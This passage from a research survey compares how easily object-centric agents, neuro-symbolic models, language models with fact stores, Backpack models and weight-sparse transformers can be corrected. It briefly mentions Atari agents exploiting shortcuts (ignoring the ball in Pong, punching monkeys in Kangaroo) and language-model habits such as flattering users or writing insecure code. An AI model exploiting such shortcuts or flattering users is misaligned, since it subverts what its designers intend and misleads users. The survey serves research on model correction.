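A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. Fixed functions then calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers convert the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. The objects come from the game's memory instead of slot attention, so the experiments avoid most of the problems with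 splitting and merging.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. SCoBots learned to win comfortably, but their decision trees chose moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay. In a test with random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlated at 0.996.

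To confirm the shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores dropped to the level of random play (−20.7 in the original game) for both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents, which see only pixels. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not show how heavily the agents depended on the opponent.

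The correction was to remove the opponent from the list of objects. The corrected agents scored 17.5 in the original game, compared with 17.2 for uncorrected SCoBots and 16.4 for deep agents. They could also win when the opponent was invisible, by hitting steep shots that were hard to return.

Delfosse and colleagues also describe a narrower correction, which would drop only the distance between the paddles and keep the opponent's position. But they tested removing the opponent entirely, along with several properties and relations they considered unnecessary, such as colours. The small rise in the original score therefore can't be attributed to removing the opponent alone.

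More importantly, the correction required training, because removing the opponent changes the inputs to the action network. The guided agents took 5 hours and 42 minutes to train on Pong, which is less than the 7 hours and 41 minutes for unguided SCoBots and the nearly 11 hours for deep agents, whereas a concept override is instant. The deep agents also received no correction, though they could have been trained on frames with the opponent painted out. The experiment shows that readable objects and relations helped people find the shortcut and specify a remedy, but it doesn't show that the same remedy would have failed on a dense agent.

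### Corrections in other games

The same researchers guided SCoBots in the other eight games by removing concepts, adding rewards, or both. In Kangaroo, agents collected points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor instead of climbing to rescue the young kangaroo. An extra reward for moving toward the young kangaroo led them to complete the level.

In Skiing, agents had to learn to pass between pairs of flags. The first extra reward, based on distance to the flags, produced agents that stopped between two flags and stayed there. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. The average score rose from −23,004, worse than random play, to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player. Named objects made both rewards easy to write but did not prevent the first from having an unintended effect.

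Removing concepts that looked unnecessary to an expert could also do harm. In Boxing, the average score was 97.1 without guidance and 69.0 with it. The guided agents had lost access to earlier positions, speeds and velocities, which may have made it harder to follow the other boxer.

The object lists may not need to be near-perfect. When the researchers made the program miss 5 percent of objects and randomly shifted positions by a few pixels, SCoBots that kept their neural network learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo as they did without these errors. This is encouraging, though random errors are easier to average out than those of a detector that repeatedly merges the same two objects.

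*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a questionnaire in which people rate how easily they could correct several Pong programs. Such ratings are useful for designers, but they measure confidence, which is weaker evidence than a program's score after someone has corrected it.

### Whether objects prevent the shortcut

Later experiments tested whether object lists make agents robust before anyone corrects them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) changed Atari games in ways that should make them easier or about as hard. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The score of a pixel agent trained with PPO, the algorithm SCoBots also use, fell from 18 to −15. Another pixel agent, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6.

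Human players improved on 13 of 15 altered games, while most agents got worse. Object-based agents coped well with color changes but, like other agents, often failed when the rules or the behavior of other characters changed. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, at 20 percent. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing the world as objects helps but is not enough.

How the positions are written matters a great deal. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) compared agents that received each object's position on the screen with agents that received its position relative to the player. The table shows their Pong results beside those from 2024. The "simple network" reads the objects as a fixed list, while the transformer can read them in any order.

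| Agent | Experiment | Original game | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Delfosse and colleagues | 16.4 | Random level |
| SCoBot, uncorrected | Delfosse and colleagues | 17.2 | Random level |
| SCoBot, opponent removed | Delfosse and colleagues | 17.5 | Still able to play |
| Pixels | Derstroff and colleagues | 17 | 17 |
| Screen positions, simple network | Derstroff and colleagues | 18 | −19 |
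| Screen positions, transformer | Derstroff and colleagues | 18 | −20 |
| Relative positions, simple network | Derstroff and colleagues | 18 | 18 |
| Relative positions, transformer | Derstroff and colleagues | 13 | 14 |

The two pixel agents gave opposite results. The 2026 agent trained for twice as many frames and with different software, and either difference might explain why it could play without seeing the opponent. It might still fail against a visible opponent that stands still, since misleading information can hurt performance more than missing information. Pixel agents do not always depend on seeing the opponent's paddle, and object-based agents often do.

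With relative positions, the agents kept playing even though no expert had found the problem first. Relative positions don't always prevent the shortcut, however, because SCoBots also had access to distances between objects and still learned it.

Across ten altered games, agents given relative positions lost 4 to 7 percent of their performance, about the same as the pixel agent's 7 percent. Agents given screen positions lost 30 to 62 percent. In a different test that shifted the whole picture, the pixel agent lost 88 percent, much more than the object agents, and those with relative positions were almost unaffected. Object lists therefore protect against some changes and can increase the damage from others.

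Slots come out in random order, so a model that reads them by their place in a list could fail even if every slot holds the right object. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the object list, the simple network lost 85 to 93 percent of its performance, while the transformer lost almost nothing.

### New combinations of familiar properties

There is much more evidence on generalization than on correction, but it bears on correction only indirectly. A model that handles new combinations well may need fewer corrections without being any easier to correct. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that had seen, say, red cubes and blue spheres could answer questions about blue cubes.

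They created three kinds of artificial scenes and reserved 20 percent of all combinations of properties for the final test. The training images covered a large, medium or small share of the possible combinations. For the dense representation, they used the 256 feature vectors that DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, computes for each image. For the slot representation, they trained a DINOSAUR model to compress these vectors into seven slots. A transformer with two or five layers then answered the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about new combinations.

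| Scenes and training variety | Two layers, dense | Two layers, slots | Five layers, dense | Five layers, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, large | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, small | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, large | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, small | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, large | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, small | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

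Slots helped most when the transformer answering the questions was small. With five layers and varied training data, the dense representation did better than slots on all three kinds of scenes. It also needed more computation, because the transformer processed 256 vectors instead of seven. On the varied Super-CLEVR data, the dense representation matched the slots' best result with 1.5 times the computation and beat it by 3.5 points with three times as much.

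The researchers added a layer that compressed the dense vectors into seven, so that the comparison was at equal size. On varied CLEVRTex data, the five-layer transformer answered 78.9 percent of questions correctly with the compressed vectors and 82.5 percent with slots. On varied Super-CLEVR data, the compressed vectors did slightly better, with 65.2 percent against 64.6 percent. Slots therefore had an advantage at equal computation in some settings but not all. These figures do not include the computation used to train the slot model, which had extra training on images from each dataset.

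Kapl and colleagues gave a transformer the true properties of every visible object, as if someone had corrected every mistake in the slots. After varied training on CLEVRTex, it correctly answered nearly all the questions about new combinations, but with the least varied training it struggled to reach 80 percent. Perfect slots can still lead to wrong answers if the network that reads them has not learned to handle the combination.

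Generalization and correction are also separate questions for object-centric world models, which predict how the objects in a scene will change. Kapl and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which a slot-based model handled new combinations better, though it is unclear which part of the design was responsible. Correcting one object halfway through a prediction would be a different experiment. Spillover would also be harder to define in that experiment, because moving a ball should change the path of anything it would have hit.

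## Are explicit symbols, rules and fact stores easier to correct?

Neuro-symbolic models go further than slots by naming an object's properties. A neural network translates the input into symbols, such as "large", "gray" and "cube", and a rule or program computes the answer from them. Some language models similarly look up facts in a database that people can read and edit.

### Rewriting a rule

Suppose a model sorts pictures of simple objects into classes, and a picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The model first lists the objects it detects, for example a large blue cube, a large red cylinder and a small green sphere. A program then compares this list with a rule for each class.

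If the large cube was gray in every training picture, the program might contain the rule "a large gray cube and a large cylinder", and the picture above would not match it. Deleting the word "gray" corrects the answer for this picture and for every other picture with a large cube of a different colour. This edit requires no retraining and leaves the rules for the other classes unchanged.

Editing a written rule works only if the program computes the answer from that rule and the symbols mean what they appear to mean. In some neuro-symbolic models, a second neural network replaces the program, so there is no written rule to edit.

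### Feedback about symbols and about pixels

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) studied a model of this second kind in *Right for the Right Concept*. They created the CLEVR-Hans pictures, named partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The smaller set, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes with 3,000 training pictures each. Class 1 follows the rule above, and its large cube is always gray in training but can be any colour in the test. Class 2 has a small metal cube and a small sphere, which is always metal in training but can be rubber in the test. Class 3 has no misleading property.

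The researchers compared a dense image network with a neuro-symbolic model. In the latter, slot attention found the objects and described their properties, and a small transformer predicted the class from the descriptions. Both models received simulated feedback on the reasons for their answers. For the dense network, the feedback marked the outlines of the relevant objects. For the neuro-symbolic model, it marked the relevant properties, such as "large" and "cube". Further training then added a penalty:

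penalty = λ × average of (a − e)²

Here *e* measures how much a pixel region or property influenced the answer, and *a* is 1 if it should matter and 0 if not. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test pictures without the misleading properties. CLEVR-Hans7 is a larger set with seven classes, four of which have misleading properties.

| Pictures and model | Without feedback | With feedback |
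|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, dense, feedback on pixels | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, neuro-symbolic, feedback on symbols | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, dense, feedback on pixels | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, neuro-symbolic, feedback on symbols | 91.0 | 95.0 |

All of these models were at least 96 percent accurate on pictures that kept the misleading properties, so the neuro-symbolic model had learned to rely on them too. On CLEVR-Hans3, only feedback on symbols helped much. An outline around the gray cube covers both its colour and its shape, so feedback on pixels can't indicate that the shape matters and the colour doesn't. But on CLEVR-Hans7, feedback on pixels gained 4.8 points and feedback on symbols 4.0.

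The neuro-symbolic model also received more information in the comparison. Its feedback contained the true rule for each class, and its object detector had already been trained on similar scenes with labeled properties. The dense network received only outlines. The experiment therefore shows that people can use symbols to state a correction that outlines cannot express, but not that a dense network would have failed with equally informative feedback, such as extra pictures of cubes in other colors.

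Stammer and colleagues also tried a single general instruction, that gray should never affect the answer. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0 to 83.5 percent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 percent. Since the classes have equally many test pictures, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 percent. The results varied considerably between training runs, so the size of this drop is uncertain, but it is a large side effect for an instruction that should have been harmless. The instruction was applied as a training penalty to a transformer as dense as any other. Deleting a word from a written rule for class 1 would be much less likely to affect the other classes.

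When the researchers replaced the detected symbols with the true ones, the model with full feedback made almost no mistakes. Most of the mistakes that remained after feedback therefore came from misread objects, which no change to the rules could fix.

### When symbols mean the wrong things

The object detector in those experiments learned its symbols from labels. Other neuro-symbolic models are trained with labels only for the final answers, so they can learn any symbols that lead the program to those answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analyze the resulting "reasoning shortcuts", in which a model is highly accurate but its concepts have unintended meanings. They conclude that these shortcuts are hard to deal with and cast doubt on how far people can trust existing neuro-symbolic models.

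*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model that sees two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, assigns a symbol to each, and adds them. Training provides only the correct sums, and the sums in this example remain correct even if the model swaps 1 and 2.

| Digits in the pictures | Right sum | Model's symbols | Model's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
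| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 |

The model makes no errors on these sums, so further training on them would not correct the swap. But if someone changes the rule from addition to subtracting the second digit from the first, the swap causes wrong answers, even though the new rule is correct and the program applies it correctly. For pictures of 3 and 1, the model computes 3 − 2 and answers 1 instead of 2. For 2 and 1, it answers −1 instead of 1. Even under the old rule, a new pair such as 1 and 1 would give 4 instead of 2.

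Correcting only some of the symbols can also make a right answer wrong, as it can in a concept bottleneck. Suppose the pictures show 1 and 2, but the model reads them as 2 and 1 and still answers 3. If a person corrects only the first symbol, the model adds 1 and 1 and answers 2.

Once somebody notices a consistent swap, they can easily repair it by exchanging the two labels. But the same training sums would also allow the model to read every 1 as 0 and every 2 as 3. It would then use one symbol for two different digits, and exchanging labels could not separate them.

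### How many labels prevent a shortcut

In this example, adding one more training sum, 1 + 3 = 4, is enough. The model can then no longer misread the 1, so it must also read the 2 correctly. In larger tasks it may be hard to find examples that rule out every wrong reading, so researchers have also looked for remedies that act on the symbols themselves.

One such remedy trains the model to reconstruct its input from the symbols. That would discourage it from using one symbol for both 0 and 1, because the symbol would not determine which digit to draw. It would not prevent the swap, since the model could learn to draw a 1 whenever it received the symbol "2". *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of reconstruction and of labeling the concepts directly.

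Even a few labels can be effective. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that an earlier remedy required dense labels on many examples, which can be costly. It proposes a model that represents concepts through prototypes, or typical examples, and tests it with one labeled example per concept. The model's F1 score, which is high only if it finds most cases of a concept and raises few false alarms, was 96 percent on a task with handwritten digits and 94 percent on a visual logic task. DeepProbLog, a standard system that combines neural networks with logic programs, scored 4 and 25 percent on the same tasks.

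A single label can have a large effect because it applies to a whole group of similar inputs. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that examples of a concept lie close together in the network's internal space. Handwritten digits mostly do, but early signs of a disease in an X-ray might not, and experts would then have to label more cases. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result about bounding the risk of shortcuts. Even when a model's answers are accurate, it is worth checking its symbols against labeled examples before editing its rules.

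### Adding a fact store to a language model

For facts about the world, the symbols can be entries in a database. In an early design, Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, gave a language model a memory of 1.54 million facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each entry links a subject and a relation, such as "Charles Darwin, born in", to one or more answers, such as "United Kingdom". Given a question, the model finds the best-matching entry and mixes its content with a prediction from the model's own weights:

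final vector = λ × (vector from the weights) + (1 − λ) × (vector from the memory)

The model sets λ according to how likely the memory is to have no relevant entry. It then picks the answer whose vector best matches the result.

To test whether facts could be added, the researchers removed the facts behind a set of trivia questions from both the training text and the memory. The model answered 38.7 percent of the questions correctly. When they added the facts to the memory without retraining the model, its accuracy rose to 48.0 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for a model that had seen the facts all along.

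Replacing facts was harder than adding them. Verga and colleagues changed the answer to every test question to a plausible alternative and edited the memory to match, but the model gave the new answer only 30 percent of the time. They attribute the difference to the replacements contradicting facts already stored in the model's weights, whereas the added facts had been new to the weights.

The mixing formula shows how this can happen. Suppose someone changes Darwin's birthplace to France in the model's memory. The weights give the United Kingdom a score of 5 and France a score of 1, and the edited memory gives them 0 and 4. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 1.5 and 3.1, so the edit succeeds. If λ is 0.6, the totals are 3.0 and 2.2, and the model still answers "United Kingdom" even though the memory entry was changed as intended. If the weights instead scored both countries at 1, as they might for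 an unfamiliar person, the totals at λ = 0.6 would be 0.6 and 2.2, and the edit would succeed.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

A more thorough solution is to keep the model from storing the facts in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* by changing the model's training text.

1. Mark the facts. GPT-4o marked up 1,000 documents, and the researchers trained a smaller model on the results to mark up the rest of a Wikipedia collection. This produced 54.6 million database entries.
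2. Insert lookups. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes "Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date; result: August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769".
3. Train on everything except the results. The model learns to predict each token from those before it, but errors on the looked-up value do not count.

In symbols, the training loss is

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

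where mₜ is 0 for tokens in a looked-up value and 1 for all others. The date still appears once more in the sentence, and there it does count. But by then the model can copy it from the result, so it gains little by memorizing it. In use, the model writes the query, the database returns the closest match, and the model continues from there.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with the model's hidden state at the point where it needs a fact. The hidden state carries more of the context than a short phrase, and the stored values can be any text instead of a fixed kind of entry. On a set of questions about little-known subjects, a 360-million-parameter model using this method answered 46.5 percent correctly, compared with 26.6 percent for a model of the same size with written queries and 16.2 percent for a dense model trained on the same text.

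### Updating and deleting facts

Both groups tested deletion with TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The models had to forget 5 percent of this material. A method passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the resulting model and one that never saw the deleted material. Deleting the database entries passed in both studies, with no further training and no loss of general ability. NPO, a leading method that changes the model's weights, also damaged answers about authors the model was supposed to remember.

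This is an almost ideal result for spillover, but the test suits fact stores unusually well. The authors in the test are fictional, so the models could not have learned about them from other text, and the training that introduced them also left the looked-up values out of the loss. Deleting a well-known fact about a real person is harder. Feldman and colleagues built their store by saving an entry each time a fact was marked in the text, which gave about 240 million entries for Wikipedia alone. A popular fact can have many differently worded copies in the store, and anyone changing it has to find them all. The older format, with one subject and one relation per entry, is more restrictive but makes the copies easier to find.

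To test updates, the Zhao group later used counterfactual questions that combine an edited fact with others, which methods that edit a model's weights often get wrong. They trained a model with 382 million parameters to answer such questions through a chain of lookups, then edited the database and tested the model on 1,000 new questions. It answered 69.6 percent correctly. Two existing editing methods that also had access to the edited facts, and used a dense model with 7 billion parameters, scored 61.8 and 19.3 percent. The small model's lead is impressive, but it was trained on more than 5,000 questions from the same collection, and its database came from the benchmark and contained exactly the facts required.

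Edits carry over to multi-step questions here because the system looks up each step in the store. If someone changes the name of a country's president, a system asked for the president's birthplace looks up the new name and then that person's birthplace. But a separate entry for "the birthplace of the president" would still give the old president's birthplace, so a store that also holds facts derived from other entries can contain contradictory facts after an edit.

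When a model uses a fact store, most failures happen while looking for the fact. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers to questions about little-known subjects and found 45 errors. In 32 of them the model retrieved the wrong text, in 12 it never looked up the relevant fact, and in one it retrieved the right answer but failed to use it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with the same title. A correction stored under the intended book would not have changed this answer. Forcing the model to look something up before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers on the full set of 1,399 questions but made 63 right answers wrong.

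### When the weights still hold the old fact

Feldman and colleagues measured what knowledge remains in the weights by blocking the model's access to its fact store. The table compares a 360-million-parameter model trained on web pages and Wikipedia with a dense model trained on the same text. The figures are percentages of correct answers or, for biographies, of statements that a reference source supports.

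| Test | Dense model | Store available | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about little-known subjects | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| General trivia | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Completing factual sentences | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Writing biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The model clearly depends on its store, but its weights also hold a good deal of factual knowledge. Some of its success without the store is probably guesswork. For example, one test sentence says that Jaideep Sahni is an Indian ___, and a model could guess the missing word, "actor", without knowing anything about him. On the other hand, the test may underestimate what the weights contain, because it requires the model to state facts without a lookup, which it rarely had to do in training.

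Facts can also enter the weights through gaps in the markup. In a check of 25 documents, the program that marks facts missed 19 of 723, or 2.6 percent, leaving them as ordinary training text that the model can memorize. If the misses are independent, a fact that occurs 100 times in the training data has a 93 percent chance of being missed at least once. A single exposure may be too little for the model to learn a fact, but the most famous facts occur many thousands of times. They are therefore the most likely to remain in the weights after their entries are deleted, and the model falls back on its weights when it finds no sufficiently similar entry.

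An update is safer than a deletion in this respect because the new entry gives the model something to copy. The high score on counterfactual questions suggests that a model trained to rely on lookups usually follows an edited entry, even when Wikipedia contradicts it. The 2020 model, which had learned the old facts through ordinary training, mostly did not follow edited entries.

A dense model that receives retrieved documents in its prompt has the same weakness as the 2020 model, because deleting a document does not change the weights. While the documents are there, its answers can be as good as those of the model with the store. With four Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the dense model in the table answered 42.5 percent of the trivia questions and completed 86.4 percent of the factual sentences. It did better than the model with the store on both, but worse on little-known subjects (33.9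 percent).

These stores all hold statements that someone can look up. Zhao and colleagues restricted theirs to facts about named people, places and things, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to separate other kinds of knowledge in the same way. A habit such as flattering the user, or a skill such as writing insecure code, has no entry that a person could delete.

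## Are language models with separated parts easier to edit?

A fact store takes facts out of a language model, but habits of word choice, rules of grammar and knowledge of whole subjects stay in the shared weights of a dense network. Some researchers have therefore tried to separate the network itself into parts, so that a person could change one part without disturbing the others.

### Several vectors for each word

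*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Backpack, a language model that stores 16 "sense vectors" for each of about 50,000 tokens. The model learns these vectors without labels, and each tends to capture a different way a word affects the text around it. For the word "science", one vector makes "fiction" and "denial" more likely, another "settled", and another "experiments".

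The model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

h = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ cₗ(xⱼ)

Here cₗ(xⱼ) is the ℓ-th sense vector of the word at position *j*, and αⱼₗ is its nonnegative weight. Each possible next token's score is the dot product of its embedding with *h*. An ordinary transformer computes the weights from the whole text, but each word's sense vectors are the same in every text.

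This makes the effect of an edit easy to calculate. Suppose someone changes a sense vector of "Nauru" so that, at full weight, it adds 4 to the score of "Yaren", the seat of the country's government. In a passage that asks for the capital, the weight might be 0.5, so the score rises by 2 and "Yaren" becomes about seven times as likely relative to the alternatives. In a passage about Nauru's beaches, the weight might be 0.02, so the score rises by only 0.08. The edit does not change these weights.

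In the 2023 experiments, the researchers made a few edits by hand. After they moved the associations of "MacBook" from Apple to HP, the model continued a sentence about the MacBook with remarks on HP's computing strategy. They also found that words such as "CEO" and "nurse" tend to have a sense vector that carries gender bias. Shrinking that vector greatly reduced the gap between "he" and "she" in a limited test.

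### One example per correction

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated such edits and compared them with fine-tuning on six sets of corrections. The model receives one simple example of each correction and is tested on harder text, such as a paragraph that describes a country at length before leading up to its capital.

| Correction | Example for training | Success in the test |
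|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis" | Capital has at least 20% probability |
| Company heads | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | Name has at least 5% probability |
| Stereotypes | A claim that researchers are coldhearted, to make less likely | Stereotype has less than 0.1% probability |
| Pronouns | "The nurse said", with "she" and "he" to balance | Probabilities within a factor of 1.5 |
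| Recent people and events | A paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | Name from her Wikipedia entry has at least 5% probability |
| Rare verbs | "The pilots screen incoming flight data" | Right verb form at least 16 times as likely as the wrong one |

A strict rule limits the damage. The researchers measured the model's average loss on ordinary web text and accepted a corrected model only if

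loss after / loss before ≤ 1 + ε

They tried three limits, setting ε to 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. For a model with a loss of 3, the strictest limit allows an increase of 0.00003. Damage to one related fact could still have little effect on the average over ordinary text, so they also tested near misses. For example, after a correction about Japan's capital, the model should still name Kyoto in a passage about that city's temples.

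Their method, sense fine-tuning, trains only about ten of the 804,112 sense vectors for each example. It selects those with much more weight in the training example than in ordinary text. For Nauru, it selected vectors belonging to "aur", a fragment of the name.

GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters, has no sense vectors, but it can borrow a correction from a Backpack 35 times smaller. The researchers ran the Backpack with and without the correction and added the difference to GPT-J's predictions:

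log p(new) = log p(GPT-J) + β [log p(corrected Backpack) − log p(original Backpack)] + constant

Suppose the correction raises the Backpack's probability for "Yaren" from 1 to 5 percent, and GPT-J's original probability is 6 percent. With β = 1, GPT-J's probability rises to about 25 percent, which is enough to pass the test.

The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the success rate, averaged over the six sets. LoRA is the lightweight form of fine-tuning that Yan and colleagues also used as a comparison.

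| Model and method | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, all parameters | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Backpack, LoRA | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Backpack, sense vectors | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J, all parameters | 11.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, LoRA | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J with corrected Backpack | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

At the strictest limit, the sense vectors have a clear advantage, but the gains are small. The Backpack's success rate rose from 29.6 to 34.4 percent, so it still failed most of the tests. At the two looser limits, fine-tuning GPT-J itself was the best way to correct it.

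Most of the Backpack's gain at the strictest limit came from pronouns (12.0 points) and rare verbs (10.6 points). On capitals, the Backpack gained only 2.6 points, compared with 2.0 for fine-tuning all the parameters. This makes sense because an edited sense vector always favors the same words, which suits correcting a bias or a verb form better than correcting a fact. If someone asks which country has its government in Yaren, the edited vectors for "Nauru" don't affect the answer because that word isn't in the question.

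Editing dense models also works much better on facts when the editor has slightly more information. Hewitt and colleagues applied MEMIT to Pythia 6.9B, a dense model about the size of GPT-J, at the middle limit. With only the example sentence, MEMIT added 2.7 points on capitals. When they also marked which words named the subject, it added 21.0 points on capitals, 21.8 on company heads and 32.2 on pronouns. The Backpack's corrections added 6.4, 1.0 and 5.0 points to GPT-J on these three tasks at the same limit. But MEMIT did not help on rare verbs (−0.2 points), where the Backpack's corrections added 18.1.

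At the looser limits, sense fine-tuning did more harm on the near misses than other fine-tuning did, but at the strictest it did almost none. The experiment is also somewhat dated, since GPT-J came out in 2021, and the Backpack has only 170 million parameters, so it is uncertain how much of the advantage would carry over to current models.

### Removing most of the connections

A Backpack still uses a dense transformer to decide how much weight each sense vector gets. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the whole network readable. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

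The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same overall loss.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

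1. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark. It copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value favors the matching mark.

The circuit uses nine connections, but its main parts have 41 in total. Editing one of the nine should therefore be more precise than editing a whole part, which could affect other behavior.

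A second circuit shows why understanding a mistake may not be enough to correct it. It determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and classifies the list as nested if the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would lower the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the problem.

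| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Right | Wrong |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Right | Right |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Wrong | Right |

No threshold gets all three right, because the long nested list has a lower average than the short flat one. The model would have to count brackets instead of averaging them, and changing a single weight can't make that happen. The circuit shows exactly why the model fails, but fixing it would still require a new mechanism or more training.

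Gao and colleagues came closest to a correction when they used a sparse model to steer a dense one. They trained the sparse model to match the computations of a finished dense model, along with simple maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. They then gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and translated that change back to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar attempt to make it put a colon after "return True" had a weaker effect. Both demonstrations turned right answers into wrong ones, and the researchers measured only the probability of the new token, which doesn't show whether the edits affected other behavior. Another reason for caution is that in a small test by Yan and colleagues, editing a sparse unit was no more precise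 than an ordinary rank-one edit.

Single weights might be better targets than whole circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To check the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. The rule passed if the first test undid at least 75 percent of the damage and the second undid at most 25 percent.

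In two sparse models, 15.0 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights had a rule for when the weight matters that held up reliably across ten new samples of text, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. (The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the study's looser check on a single new sample.) A weight that matters only after "import" should be fairly safe to edit, since the edit would have little effect anywhere else. But even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights had no such rule. The rules also don't describe what a weight computes, so they give little guidance on what its new value should be.

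It is also unclear whether this approach can reach the behavior that people most want to correct. In a comment on leogao (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the forum post that announced the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to larger circuits. He presumed that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions involve "a lot more than just two neurons and two attention channels". The bracket circuit supports this worry. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation-mark circuit, and that count leaves out dozens of minor units. But it may be possible to change a broad disposition by adjusting a small part of the model, even if the circuit behind it is large. Vetter and colleagues brought misaligned dense models back to nearly normal behavior by steering single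 features.

### Installing an association in a spare unit

Ordinary dense models may already have room for separate parts. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the design of GPT-2 Small and looked for feed-forward units that it hardly used. Such a unit can hold a new association of the form "after token A, favor token B" without further training. The edit sets the unit's incoming weights to match the average state of the layer when A is the current token, and its outgoing weights to the direction that raises B's score.

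With a well-chosen strength, B typically rose from 578th to first among the possible next tokens after A. Elsewhere it barely moved, from 778th to 782nd, and the model's loss rose by 0.25 percent. Results were less consistent over a wider range of tokens, layers and strengths. Oskin counted an edit as a success if B reached the top ten after A, did not become more likely elsewhere, and added less than 10 percent to the loss. In this wider test, 25 percent of edits succeeded. Adding a threshold, so that the unit stays off unless the signal for A is strong, raised the share to 75 percent.

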